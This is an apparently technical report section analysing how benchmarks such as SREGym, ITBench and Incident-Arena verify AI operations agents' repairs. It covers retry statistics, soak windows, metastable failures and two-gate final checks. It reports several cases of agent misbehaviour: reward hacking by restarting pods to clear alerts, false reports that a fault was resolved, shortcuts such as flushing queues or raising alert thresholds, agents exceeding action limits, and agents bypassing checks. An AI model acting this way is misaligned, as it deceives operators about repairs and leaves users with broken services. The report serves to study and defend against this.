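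False rejections also reduce the share of stops that are true successes. If the check runs too early and rejects half of all good repairs ($b = 0.5$, with $a = 0.05$), that share falls from 83 to 71 percent, because the agent undoes half of the working repairs it finds, and each extra attempt is another chance for a false pass.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, mainly because some faults are beyond an agent's abilities. Suppose that the agent repairs half of all faults with probability 0.4 per attempt and can never repair the others. The average is still 0.2, and with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.05, a pass on the first attempt is right 83 percent of the time. A pass on the fifth attempt is right only 51 percent of the time, because the agent has already repaired most of the faults it can. On the tenth attempt the figure is 9 percent. Over all ten attempts, 66 percent of stops are true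 successes. An operator should therefore trust a pass after many failures less than an early one.

The AIOpsLab results roughly fit this pattern. If every problem had the same 15.4 percent chance of being repaired on each attempt, ten attempts with perfect checks would solve about 81 percent of them. Stratus solved 69 percent. A lower rate is expected if some problems are much harder than others, but with 13 problems the difference could be due to chance.

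The verdicts are not independent either. If a check can't detect a certain fault, it will pass the broken service on the first attempt, and the agent will never use its retries. If a component unrelated to the incident is permanently broken, a strict health check will reject every repair until the retries run out. Stratus also gives the agent the list of failures after each attempt, which helps it find the fault but shows it which symptoms it must remove to pass. A later wrong repair may therefore be more likely to pass than an earlier one.

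### Retrying on a noisier system

SREGym reports results for newer models. Clark and colleagues ran each of four combinations of agent and model three times on all 90 problems, with and without unrelated disturbances, which they call noise. The table gives the percentage of runs with a successful repair and the percentage with a correct diagnosis.

| Agent and model | Repair, no noise | Repair, noise | Diagnosis, no noise | Diagnosis, noise |
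|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 59.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 40.4 | 38.1 |

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate on the quiet system, but its rate fell 17 points when the noise began, from about 212 successful runs out of 270 to 165. No other combination changed by more than two points. Stratus lost the most on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier test environments lacked. Its repair rate on those problems fell from 59.0 to 30.8 percent, while Claude Code's rose from 74.4 to 76.9 percent.

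Worse diagnosis explains little of the drop. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89.2 percent of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 61.5 percent of those it had not. If noise had lowered only the share of correct diagnoses, from 61.5 to 51.5 percent, the repair rate would have been

$$0.515 \times 0.892 + 0.485 \times 0.615 \approx 0.758,$$

a loss of about 3 points. Most of the remaining loss occurred because repairs failed more often whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. After a correct diagnosis the success rate fell to 77.0 percent, and after a wrong one to 44.3. This calculation is rough, since the failures that Stratus diagnosed correctly under noise may not have been the same ones as before.

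Clark and colleagues did no experiment to isolate the cause, but their appendices contain a partial explanation. They found that Stratus often ran out of time under noise, and they infer that it had to investigate much more. The average number of repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis fell from 3.82 to 1.61, so the agent made less use of the feature meant to help it recover. SREGym's 1,800-second limit is tight for a retry loop. One of Stratus's nine successes on AIOpsLab took 2,008 seconds, and waiting 300 seconds before each verdict would use up the whole limit in six attempts.

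Timeouts may be only part of the explanation. During repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis, the agent made an average of 66.2 read-only queries without noise and 21.6 with it, which is hard to reconcile with the agent investigating more under noise. False acceptances, for instance after a disturbance that ended by itself, would also reduce the number of attempts. False rejections should increase it unless time runs out first. Clark and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in a timeout and how many in a wrong pass, so their data are not enough to separate these causes.

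The results also don't establish how much undo-and-retry helps a newer model. Clark and colleagues credit it for Stratus's high score on the quiet system, but they did not test Stratus without it. Claude Code, using the same model without Stratus's loop, came within three points of Stratus on the quiet system and scored 15 points higher under noise. With Kimi K2.5, which Clark and colleagues consider a weaker model, Stratus had the lowest repair rate of the four on the quiet system, even with the same loop. It averaged fewer than two attempts even after a wrong diagnosis.

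## How long must a check watch before a pass means recovery?

In the wrong-binary run, Stratus stopped after its workload check had sent 120 requests in 9 seconds without an error. To conclude from this that the service has recovered, an operator has to assume that other requests would also have succeeded and that the service will still work a minute later. Sending more requests makes the first assumption safer, but the operator can test the second only by watching for longer.

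### What a run of clean requests rules out

Suppose that each request fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ requests in a row succeed is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians exclude a value of $p$ with 95 percent confidence if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that $n$ clean requests leave possible:

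$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For Stratus's 120 requests, that is about 2.5 percent. A service that fails one request in 100 would pass this check 30 percent of the time, and one that fails one in 1,000 would pass 89 percent of the time.

If the operators have promised that 99.9 percent of requests will succeed, the check needs about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure to support a claim that the service meets the target. At Stratus's rate of 13.3 requests per second, that takes 3.75 minutes. A target of 99.99 percent needs ten times as many requests, which would take 37.5 minutes, longer than SREGym's limit for a whole attempt.

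The 95 percent applies to a single check, but an agent that retries will run the check many times. If each of ten attempts left the service with an error rate of 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one of them would pass is about 40 percent. An agent that keeps sending requests until 120 in a row succeed is even more likely to pass wrongly. At the same error rate, it would pass after about 800 requests on average, or one minute at Stratus's rate.

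A check that tolerates no errors, like Stratus's, also rejects more good repairs as the sample grows. For example, a service that fails one request in 10,000 has a tenth of the failure rate that a 99.9 percent target allows, but a check that requires 3,000 clean requests would reject it 26 percent of the time. Allowing one error reduces this to about 8 percent, but the check then needs about 4,740 requests to give the same assurance, which takes six minutes instead of four.

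Sending the requests faster would shorten the check, but requests sent within the same second are not independent, because they reach the same pods and caches under the same load. The hotel application in SREGym's retry problem receives 3,000 requests per second. A check at that rate would have its sample in one second, but those 3,000 requests may be little more informative about the next hour than 30.

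### Faults that come and go

Suppose that a fault strikes for $d$ seconds every $T$ seconds, and that a check watches for $w$ seconds from a random moment. The check meets the fault if it starts during a strike or less than $w$ seconds before one. Those starting moments add up to $w + d$ seconds in each cycle, so the chance of meeting the fault is

$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{w+d}{T}\right).$$

If a fault strikes for 5 seconds every minute, a 9-second check started at a random time has a 14/60, or 23 percent, chance of overlapping a strike. The other 77 percent of the time, it misses the fault no matter how many requests it sends. A 55-second check would always overlap a strike, but the overlap may be too short to include a request, so watching for a full minute is safer.

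Such faults appear in *Incident-Arena*, by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), a live test environment with 20 repair tasks. In two of the tasks, a chat application stalls every minute, and the planted faults include one in the controller for database maintenance. The final check watches traffic for 180 seconds, long enough for three of these cycles. It starts at the beginning of a cycle in the simulated load, so an agent can't get an easier test by choosing when to stop.

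Production traffic has cycles too, and they are much longer. A repair made at three in the morning may hold until the midday peak and then fail, and few operators would keep an agent waiting nine hours to find out. Several short checks spread over time can help. If a fault occurs for one minute every hour, a single 45-second watch has a 3 percent chance of overlapping it. Five 9-second watches, one every 12 minutes, have a nearly 10 percent chance with the same amount of test traffic, but the agent or another program has to keep running for most of the hour.

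### A repair that lasted less than a second

The formula assumes that the check starts at a random moment, but agents usually test right after a repair, when a returning fault is least likely to be visible. This timing mattered in a stress test that Fu and colleagues built from a task with a database fault in a business administration application. They added an external process that re-applied the fault about once per second. The agent could not reach that process, so no repair could last. At the end, the agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault.

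Fu and colleagues ran one combination of model and agent program 17 times each on this version and the original task. On the original, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time. On the modified version, it reported the fault as unresolved in 6 runs and as resolved in 11. The logs of those 11 runs all contain a test write to the database, made by the agent, that succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned.

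The grading accepted the word "resolved" as a sufficient diagnosis, so only the checks on the service's behaviour could stop a false report from passing. Those checks rejected all 11 false reports. By the reasoning above, 11 correct verdicts out of 11 rule out only a false acceptance rate above about 24 percent. The fault also came back every second, which made it easy to catch for a check that watches for minutes. A fault that struck for 5 seconds every 10 minutes would escape a 180-second watch 69 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues present the result as evidence about their checks. It can't establish how often agents in general make false reports, because it comes from one configuration on one altered task.

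Ordinary automation can undo a repair in the same way. Suppose a deployment tool re-applies a stored configuration every five minutes, and the stored copy contains the wrong port number. If an agent corrects only the running system, posts will succeed for up to five minutes. To catch this, a check would have to watch past the tool's next run or read the stored copy.

### Failures that outlive their cause

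A service can also stay broken after the event that broke it has ended. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this a "metastable failure". *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for such failures, based on examples from years of running large systems. Brooker (2021), reviewing that paper on his blog, objects that it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about similar problems.

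SREGym's retry problem is a typical case. It has a 50-millisecond timeout, 30 retries and 3,000 requests per second. Suppose that one of the hotel's internal services can answer 4,000 calls per second (an invented figure) and that each request needs one call.

1. In normal operation, the service has capacity to spare. Calls return well within 50 milliseconds and nobody retries.
2. A burst of processor stress halves the capacity to 2,000 calls per second. Calls now arrive faster than the service can answer them, and a queue forms.
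3. Within about a tenth of a second, the queue is so long that new calls wait more than 50 milliseconds. The callers give up and try again.
4. Each request can now produce up to 31 calls, so 3,000 requests per second become as many as 93,000 calls.
5. The stress ends and the capacity returns to 4,000, but the queue stays full. The service spends its time answering calls whose callers have already given up.

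At this point the service is running at full capacity but completing almost no useful work. A component health check may well pass because no process has crashed, and a check that counts answered calls may well pass too. A workload check would detect the failures.

The system can't recover by itself because, with 31 calls per request, the load would have to fall below about 130 requests per second before the service could keep up. Before the burst, it handled 3,000 comfortably. Reducing the number of retries from 30 to 2 would not be enough either, since 3,000 requests could still produce 9,000 calls. The metastable problems that Clark and colleagues describe each combine a faulty application setting with a limit on processor time or memory. They similarly report that correcting only the setting does not end the symptoms. The full repair is to remove the limit and restart the application,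 which clears the accumulated work.

The same reading can occur during a recovery or a relapse. A queue of 300 calls may be shrinking because the repair worked or growing because the retry storm is starting again. Two readings taken some seconds apart would show the direction. The ratio of calls to requests also helps, because it stays near 1 in a healthy system and rises as soon as callers begin to retry.

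Recovery is harder to confirm if the agent restarts the service and changes nothing else. The restart empties the queue, and the service again has more capacity than it needs. Every request then succeeds until the next burst of processor stress, whether the check watches for 225 seconds or several hours. Huang (2022) calls this state "vulnerable" in slides, distinguishing it from both a stable state and the failure itself. A check cannot tell a vulnerable system from a stable one by watching it under normal conditions, however long it watches. It has to inspect the retry settings, as SREGym's check does when it tests whether the target fault is gone, or provoke the failure with a short burst of load, which could cause a second outage on a production system.

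No agent in SREGym identified both the faulty setting and the resource limit in any metastable problem. They usually found the setting, which was visible in the records of individual requests, and missed the limit, which produced no errors. Some runs still passed after the agent had corrected the setting and restarted the affected services. Clark and colleagues do not report whether those systems would have withstood another burst.

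An agent's own repair can also trigger such a failure. Huang's survey of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 metastable failures, and engineers' errors made up about 45 percent of the triggers. For instance, restarting every copy of a service at once reduces its capacity while customers keep sending requests. Engineers often end a metastable failure by turning some requests away until the system catches up. A check run during that time tests the service below its normal load, so it has to run again after all the traffic has returned.

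### What waiting costs

A longer watch prolongs the outage when a repair has failed, because the agent waits longer before trying something else. It doesn't affect users when the repair has worked, because the service is already answering them. A check can avoid most of the delay by rejecting the repair at the first error. In the wrong-binary run, where nearly every request failed after the first attempt, such a check would have rejected the repair in less than a second.

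Some good repairs take effect slowly, as in the hotel run, where Stratus waited 300 seconds before testing its second repair. A check that rejects at the first error would wrongly reject such repairs, so it needs a settling time in which errors don't count. Stratus only waited during that time, then based its verdict on 117 requests. If it had sent requests at the same pace throughout, it would have collected about 3,500 and seen when the errors stopped.

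The delay is large compared with the time agents take. In SREGym, the average time to repair a failure on the quiet system ranged from 376 seconds for Codex to 1,349 seconds for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, counting timed-out runs as 1,800 seconds. A 225-second watch would add 60 percent to Codex's average and 17 percent to Stratus's.

An undetected relapse can do far more harm than this. Huang gives 4 to 10 hours as the most common outage length in the survey. If 5 percent of early passes hid a four-hour relapse, the average would be 12 minutes of outage per early pass, and a few minutes of watching would be worthwhile if they caught most of the relapses. That estimate is probably too high for most services. The 5 percent is invented, companies tend to publish reports on their worst incidents, and the hours include time engineers spent on repairs after noticing the problem.

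A longer watch is also more likely to overlap with an unrelated disturbance. If SREGym's two-minute disturbances start together every five minutes, the formula for periodic faults gives the chance of an overlap. The table compares that chance with the benefit of the watch at 13.3 requests per second.

| Length of watch | Clean requests | Highest error rate still possible | Meets a 5-second fault every minute | Meets a 5-second fault every 10 minutes | Meets a disturbance |
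|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 120 | 2.5% | 23% | 2% | 43% |
| 60 seconds | 800 | 0.37% | 100% | 11% | 60% |
| 180 seconds | 2,400 | 0.12% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 8,000 | 0.04% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A good repair can still pass the check if a disturbance occurs during the watch. If one disturbance in ten caused an error that the check counted, a 9-second watch would reject about 4 percent of good repairs and a 180-second watch 10 percent. In SREGym, noise barely changed three of the four repair rates, so the final check probably rejected few good repairs because of noise. That may be because the check is short, since a check of a few seconds would often fall between disturbances. Fu and colleagues point out that the description of SREGym's check mentions no period of watching.

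A longer watch can't separate a recurring fault from a passing disturbance, because it is more likely to catch both. Repeating the watch after a failure can help, since a fault that recurs every minute will also fail the second watch, while a pod that crashed once and recovered probably won't. But if disturbances are as frequent as in SREGym, a second watch of 180 seconds is certain to catch another one, so the check has to tolerate a few errors or it will reject good repairs again.

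## How can an agent clear the alert and leave the fault in place?

Watching a service for longer doesn't reveal a poor repair if the alert stays clear for a reason unrelated to the defect. In ITBench, an agent could often clear the alert permanently by restarting pods, whether or not that would have fixed a real fault.

### The restart case in ITBench

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 scenarios for testing agents, 42 of which concern operations. An operations scenario begins with alerts, such as a high error rate on one service, and the agent's goal is to clear them. The formal definition of success is stricter and requires the state of the system when the agent stops, $s_{t^*}$, to equal a goal state $s_G$. But the scoring counts a repair as correct if the alerts have cleared, and a system can be free of alerts in many states other than $s_G$.

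Before an agent starts, ITBench confirms that the fault has set off the expected alert. This shows that the alert responds to the fault, but something other than a repair might still clear it. Jha and colleagues anticipated that alerts can clear briefly as a live system fluctuates, so they gave their agent a tool for waiting and checking again, but this doesn't help if the alert stays clear while the fault remains. Fu and colleagues still described ITBench's criterion in the same way in 2026. They also list a newer offshoot, ITBench-AA, which grades only the diagnosis of recorded failures and so has no repairs to check.

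Chen and colleagues inspected Stratus's runs on 18 repair problems from ITBench and found that in eight of them, the injected fault did not survive a restart of the failing pods. A restarted pod has a new identity, so the program that injected the fault did not target it. Stratus restarted the failing pods one by one, and the alert cleared. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not work in reality, especially for persistent faults such as wrong settings and defective hardware.

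They also ran Stratus on these problems without some of its features, again using GPT-4o:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1,721 seconds | $6.11 |
| No retry | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | 267 seconds | $0.72 |
| Retry without undo | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1,712 seconds | $5.13 |

Eight of the nine successes in the full version were restart cases. Retrying solved at least seven problems that a single attempt did not, and at least six of those must have been restart cases. The agent only had to keep trying until something cleared the alert, without knowing anything about the injector.

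Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab, where changes left behind by failed attempts blocked later attempts. It made no difference on ITBench. To explain why, Chen and colleagues examined the commands Stratus ran in the eight restart problems. About 15 percent of its actions deleted pods that Kubernetes recreates automatically, so there was nothing to undo. About 44 percent of the commands that changed the system were mistakes that Stratus could easily notice and correct in its next attempt, such as specifying a container image that does not exist. Most of the rest were direct restarts and redeployments, which removed the fault.

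The equal scores do not show that undo was useless, because ITBench would not have counted any lasting damage that set off no alert.

The restart cases also make Stratus's lead over ITBench's own agent weak evidence that Stratus is better at repairing persistent faults. ITBench's agent solved 9.2 percent of problems with GPT-4o. Stratus's success rate was more than five times as high, but outside the eight restart cases it solved only 1 problem in 10.

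### Repair, stopgap or artefact

In the restart cases, the cleared alert was probably accurate, because the fault was no longer affecting the service and requests could succeed again. But this does not show that the agent could fix the same failure in production.

A cleared alert can mean that the agent removed the defect, that it found a stopgap that restores service for a while, or that the test environment stopped causing the failure. Some of the fault types in ITBench illustrate the difference:

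- **A deployment specifies the wrong container image.** A restart achieves nothing, because Kubernetes builds the new pods from the same declaration. The agent has to correct the image, which is a real repair.
- **A cache grows until the service runs short of memory.** A restart empties the cache and can clear the alert, but the cache starts growing again. The restart is a stopgap.
- **An injector interrupts connections between two services.** If the injector targets one particular pod, replacing that pod ends the interruptions permanently. A real network fault might well affect the new pod too, so the success could be an artefact of the test.

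Stopgaps are a normal part of operations. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers typically analyse the root cause offline, because users are waiting for the service to return. Suppose a memory leak crashes a service after six hours, and a restart causes 20 seconds of failed requests. Restarting the service every five hours causes about 96 seconds of failures a day. Leaving it down for an hour to look for the leak would cause as many seconds of failure as about five weeks of restarts.

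Jha and colleagues document a real outage in which restoring service and preventing a recurrence took separate steps. Engineers were shrinking a search cluster to save money and removed healthy machines by mistake, which led to alerts about high error rates on services that used the cluster. The incident lasted 180 minutes. The engineers could not undo the deletion of the machines or their disks, so they used trial and error to get the system into a state where an existing recovery script could run. To prevent a recurrence, they adopted a rule that at least 24 hours must pass between deleting a machine and deleting its disks. The alerts could clear without that rule, but the same mistake could then have happened again.

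Their recovery plan also included an option to accept data loss and rebuild the missing parts of the search index. An alert on error rates would probably have cleared in that case too, so the engineers could not have used it to determine whether the data had survived.

Whether a stopgap is acceptable therefore depends on what happens next. An engineer can investigate later if the agent records that it restarted the service without finding the cause. But if the incident closes automatically when the alert clears, the fault may go uninvestigated until the service fails again. A restart can also erase evidence, such as the contents of memory, so the agent should first save what it can if doing so causes only a short delay.

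### Injecting symptoms and injecting defects

Clark and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way test environments create failures. Many environments use chaos engineering tools, which engineers normally use to test how well a system withstands disturbances. These tools kill pods, drop network packets or slow down processors. Clark and colleagues argue that the tools inject symptoms without a defect, so the only real "mitigation" is to stop the tool. They count 6 scenarios of this kind among 36 in ITBench and report that another test environment, MicroRemed, takes all its faults from one such tool.

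ITBench also contains faults that an agent can properly repair. One of its scripts blocks a service's port by adding a network policy, a Kubernetes rule about the connections a pod may accept. The policy selects pods by a label, and a replacement pod carries the same label, so the port stays blocked after a restart. The agent has to find the policy and remove or correct it, as an engineer would if a colleague had added it by mistake.

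SREGym creates defects by changing Kubernetes settings, making operating system calls fail, and causing the programs that manage applications to carry out wrong operations. The difference between a symptom and a defect isn't always clear. For example, SREGym simulates a damaged disk by making some data reads fail on one machine. A failed read is a symptom of the damage, but for the application it is a fault in the environment. A more useful test is whether the simulated fault responds to each repair as the real one would. Restarting the application on the same machine should not stop the read failures, but moving it to a machine with a good copy of the data should.

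Clark and colleagues treat the restart case as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the test instead of solving the task. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injectors run in pods that an agent can identify and disable. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent behind a proxy, and its final check probes the live system instead of relying on alerts.

Hiding the injector stops an agent from switching it off, and probing the system catches an alert that cleared only because its data stopped. Neither would have been enough in the eight restart cases, because restarting let Stratus get around the injector without finding it, and the service would probably have passed a probe afterwards. To catch such cases, the fault has to survive the restart, or the check has to trigger it again.

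### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

An agent can clear an alert by restarting pods without knowing what is wrong. SREGym measures how often repairs succeed without a correct diagnosis, and counts a repair as successful only if the target fault is gone. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for the quiet system and the second for the system with unrelated disturbances.

| Agent and model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
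|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2 / 77.0 | 61.5 / 44.3 | 30 / 35 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6 / 85.8 | 54.1 / 60.4 | 20 / 30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2 / 77.5 | 34.6 / 39.1 | 16 / 26 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 / 69.9 | 21.7 / 24.6 | 32 / 36 |

The last column is calculated from the published success rates. For example, on the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the service in 78.5 percent of runs, and in 54.8 percent it both repaired the service and diagnosed the failure correctly. It therefore repaired the service without a correct diagnosis in 23.7 percent of runs, which is 30 percent of its successful repairs.

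Clark and colleagues attribute these successes either to a familiar remedy that happened to work or to a better hypothesis that the agent formed during the repair. In the second case, the recorded diagnosis is out of date by the time the repair succeeds. SREGym does not tell the agent whether its diagnosis was right. A wrong recorded diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the agent was guessing when it made the repair.

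Some wrong diagnoses are partly right, and an agent that has found only one of two causes may know enough to restore the service. In one metastable failure, Codex found the limit on computing resources but dismissed the other cause, a faulty application setting, as a consequence of that limit.

Repairs succeeded 25 to 46 percentage points less often after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, which Clark and colleagues take as evidence that diagnosis helps guide the repair. It probably does, but the gap may exaggerate the effect, because a problem that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. That is not always the case. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, without disturbances, Claude Code repaired the service in 74.4 percent of runs but diagnosed the problem correctly in only 38.5 percent. It did both in 28.2 percent, so about 62 percent of its successful repairs followed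 a wrong diagnosis.

In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code misdiagnosed a damaged disk as a problem with the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk. An agent that acted on this diagnosis might make the application ignore failed reads. An alert on errors could then clear while the disk kept failing, and customers might receive incomplete data.

### Shortcuts that satisfy a narrow check

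Fu and colleagues name three other shortcuts that a final check has to catch: flushing a queue, granting overly broad permissions and disabling traffic. Each can satisfy a check that measures only one symptom. The table adds two more that work the same way.

| Shortcut | What a narrow check finds | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the jobs waiting in a queue | The queue has a normal length | Customers' messages or orders are lost, and the program that processes them may still be too slow |
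| Give a program access to everything | Requests no longer fail for lack of permission | A bug or an intruder in that program can now reach all the data |
| Turn off traffic to a failing component | No requests fail | Customers cannot use that part of the service |
| Make the application ignore errors | Replies carry a code for success | The replies may be empty or incomplete |
| Raise the threshold of the alert | The alert has cleared | The service is exactly as it was |

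A check can't forbid these actions outright, because each is sometimes right. Engineers divert traffic from a broken cluster on purpose, and they may delete queued jobs that will be worthless by the time the service recovers. In one of ITBench's cost-management scenarios, the fault is an alert threshold so low that it causes false alarms, and the correct repair is to raise it. Each task therefore needs its own limits on which changes are allowed and which data and protections must survive. Fu and colleagues specify these limits and reject a repair that crosses them, even if the service has recovered.

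Broad permissions also make shortcuts easier. Fu and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations tasks exceeded a limit on their actions in 56 to 68 percent of runs. Those agents may not have been trying to cheat, since an agent can exceed a limit it was never told about. Incident-Arena gives agents narrow permissions, which prevents some shortcuts, so the check doesn't have to detect them.

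Agents also sometimes get around a check deliberately. Fu and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, whose developers found that the agent had bypassed the check in 10.2 percent of runs. For Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues told other agents to try to cheat on each task, then fixed the weaknesses this exposed.

In ordinary runs, attempts to pass a check without repairing the fault are harder to count than failed checks, because the same command can also be an honest mistake. For example, an agent that flushes a queue may believe that the jobs in it are corrupt. Two people or models that read its log could agree that the jobs are gone but reasonably disagree about whether the agent was gaming the check.

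## How is a stricter final check built, and how is the check itself tested?

A final check can judge a repair by its results, without establishing whether the agent meant to cheat. For example, if it confirms that the service eventually processed every job customers submitted, it can reject a repair that deleted some of them. Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena's final check this way, with two parts they call gates. The outcome gate tests whether the service works for its users after the agent has stopped. The safety gate tests whether the repair lasts and whether the agent caused damage or exceeded its task. A run must pass both gates.

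### Measuring a healthy system first

A check on latency or errors needs a range of normal values to compare against. Incident-Arena's 20 tasks run on three applications: a chat application modelled on Slack (13 tasks), a business administration application (6) and an online shop (1). Fu and colleagues ran each application without a fault and recorded its error rate, the share of requests that succeeded, the amount of traffic, and the median and 99th-percentile latency of its main components (99 percent of requests are faster than the 99th-percentile value). They used these measurements to set the bounds for the outcome gate. Because they took the measurements only once, before any agent started, they could not adjust the bounds after seeing how the agents performed.

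They recorded latency separately for heavy and light traffic. Suppose a request normally takes 400 milliseconds at the daily peak and 80 milliseconds at night. A single limit of 500 milliseconds would accept a night-time latency of 480 milliseconds, six times the normal value.

The calibration also includes probes that write data and read it back, and others that look for duplicated or misordered records and growing queues. These probes can catch some failures that a count of error codes misses, such as an empty reply with a success code.

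### The two gates

An agent has one hour. When it declares itself finished or the hour runs out, the test program stops the agent's process so that the agent can't keep adjusting the service during grading. The 180-second soak period starts with the next load cycle. New requests keep arriving, and the outcome gate compares the success rate, latency and error rate with the bounds.

For the safety gate, the test program either restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, depending on the task, then checks that the repaired setting remains. It also compares the agent's changes with a list of what the task permits, and checks that protected data and safeguards are intact. Repeating the trigger would have exposed the restart cases in ITBench.

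The order of these tests can affect the result. A restart can empty an overloaded queue or make a program load a setting that the agent corrected but never applied. If a check restarts the service before measuring user traffic, the restart may complete the repair, and the agent may pass even though it left the work unfinished.

The final check reaches its verdict without a language model. It fails any run whose evidence is missing or malformed, unlike an alert check that passes when monitoring data stops. The drawback is that a broken monitoring component can make a good repair fail.

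### One task through both gates

In the task "maintenance-collision", the planted fault is in the component that controls maintenance of the chat application's database. Symptoms appear only under load, and the agent has to move the maintenance window to a safe second. Ten combinations of model and agent program attempted this task a total of 150 times.

The outcome gate passed 149 of the 150 runs, so a check of user traffic alone would have put the success rate above 99 percent. The safety gate rejected 41 of those 149. The remaining 108 runs passed both gates, a success rate of 72 percent.

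Some of the 41 agents had probably chosen another bad time. Across all tasks, 145 runs carried out every step of the reference repair but failed the safety gate because they had moved the maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. Such a window could pass the soak if its stalls were too short or too rare to push the measurements out of bounds within three minutes. The safety gate tests the setting directly, so it can detect an unsafe window even when no stall occurs.

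### What the second gate changes

Fu and colleagues publish both gates' verdicts for all 3,000 runs in a four-column table. Both gates passed in 1,139 runs, and both failed in 625. The other two columns are headed "Pass/Fail" (990 runs) and "Fail/Pass" (246 runs), but the headings don't show which gate is which.

The table's caption mentions the outcome gate first. If that is the order, 990 runs restored the service but failed the safety gate. The 145 unsafe maintenance windows support this reading. Only three tasks have a fault in the maintenance component, and they produced 247 safety failures if the outcome gate comes first, but only 26 if the safety gate does, which is too few to include the 145.

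One figure in the paper's text conflicts with the caption's order. The text reports 340 runs that carried out the full reference repair and failed only the outcome gate, but the table has only 246 such runs if the caption is right. The text also reports 1,948 failed runs in total, while the table has 1,861, so the two probably use different versions of the data, though that may not explain the whole gap between 340 and 246. The caption's order is still more likely, and the table below uses it.

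| Task | Passed both | Passed outcome only | Passed safety only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: maintenance collision | 108 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Chat: sends fail in strict mode, pool of 16 | 15 | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat: split message sequencer | 2 | 22 | 0 | 126 |
| Business: deletes and jobs fail | 74 | 3 | 65 | 8 |
| Shop: database statement timeout | 51 | 2 | 91 | 6 |
| All 20 tasks | 1,139 | 990 | 246 | 625 |

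The outcome gate alone would have counted 2,129 runs (71 percent) as successful, while both gates together accepted 38 percent. The safety gate rejected 990 runs, or 47 percent of those that passed the outcome gate. It prevented at most 990 false acceptances, since some of the rejected runs may have been good repairs. If the columns are in the other order, the safety gate rejected 246 of 1,385 runs, or 18 percent.

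In the shop task, most of the runs that failed did so at the outcome gate. Agents carried out the full reference repair in 93 percent of runs, and 142 of 150 runs passed the safety gate. But in 97 runs the service was outside its bounds during the soak. A check that inspected only settings and data would have accepted nearly all of these, although customers were still getting slow or failed responses.

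The soak changed no final verdict in 13 of the 20 tasks, because every run that failed the outcome gate also failed the safety gate. The safety gate's benefit is also concentrated in the chat application, which accounts for 65 percent of the runs but 863 of the 990 that passed only the outcome gate. Fu and colleagues built that application themselves, so the gap between the gates may differ on other software.

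### What other test environments check

SREGym defines each problem in a short Python class that names the application, the fault, and two oracles, one for the diagnosis and one for the repair. Clark and colleagues call the second the mitigation oracle. Because the oracle's author knows which fault the problem contains, the oracle can look for that fault directly, even when the fault is causing no errors. But the author has to foresee what an agent might break, whereas a general check of user traffic can detect some damage that nobody foresaw.

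Fu and colleagues used the documentation of several test environments to compare their checks. Two of the environments cover other kinds of infrastructure. DBA-Bench has 106 tasks on live PostgreSQL databases, and InfraBench has 12 tasks in which an agent deploys, recovers or migrates systems.

| Test environment | Re-checks the repair after a wait or restart | Checks for damage or exceeded limits |
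|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | No | No |
| ITBench | No | No |
| SREGym | No | No |
| DBA-Bench | No | Yes |
| InfraBench | Yes | Partly |
| Incident-Arena | Yes | Yes |

A "no" can also mean that the documentation doesn't mention such a check. The comparison comes from the developers of the only environment with a full "yes" in both columns, and its categories are strict. Fu and colleagues don't count SREGym's requirement that the whole system be healthy, even though it will catch some collateral damage, such as an agent breaking a neighbouring component.

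InfraBench is most similar to Incident-Arena. Fu and colleagues report that it retests a system under sustained load, after a restart and when the system is taken down. It uses a language model to flag risky commands and gives agents full administrator access instead of the narrow permissions they have in Incident-Arena.

### Runs with a known answer

Checks are programs, and they have bugs too. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, counts 7.8 percent of all patches as correct although they fail the developers' own test suite.

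The simplest way to test a check is to give it runs for which the right verdict is known. The check for each Incident-Arena task must pass a run in which a script carries out the reference repair and fail a run in which an agent does nothing. Fu and colleagues repeat both runs in every experiment, because a check can stop working when the software around it changes. In the reported experiment, all 40 verdicts were right.

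Running the check after an agent does nothing reveals whether the check wrongly passes a broken system. This test would have exposed the component health check in the wrong-binary problem, which passed while 98 percent of requests were failing. Running the check after the reference repair exposes the opposite defect, such as a check that can never pass because an unrelated pod is permanently broken. One run per task can miss occasional errors. If the check randomly rejected 10 percent of good repairs, all 20 reference repairs would still pass about 12 percent of the time ($0.9^{20}$).

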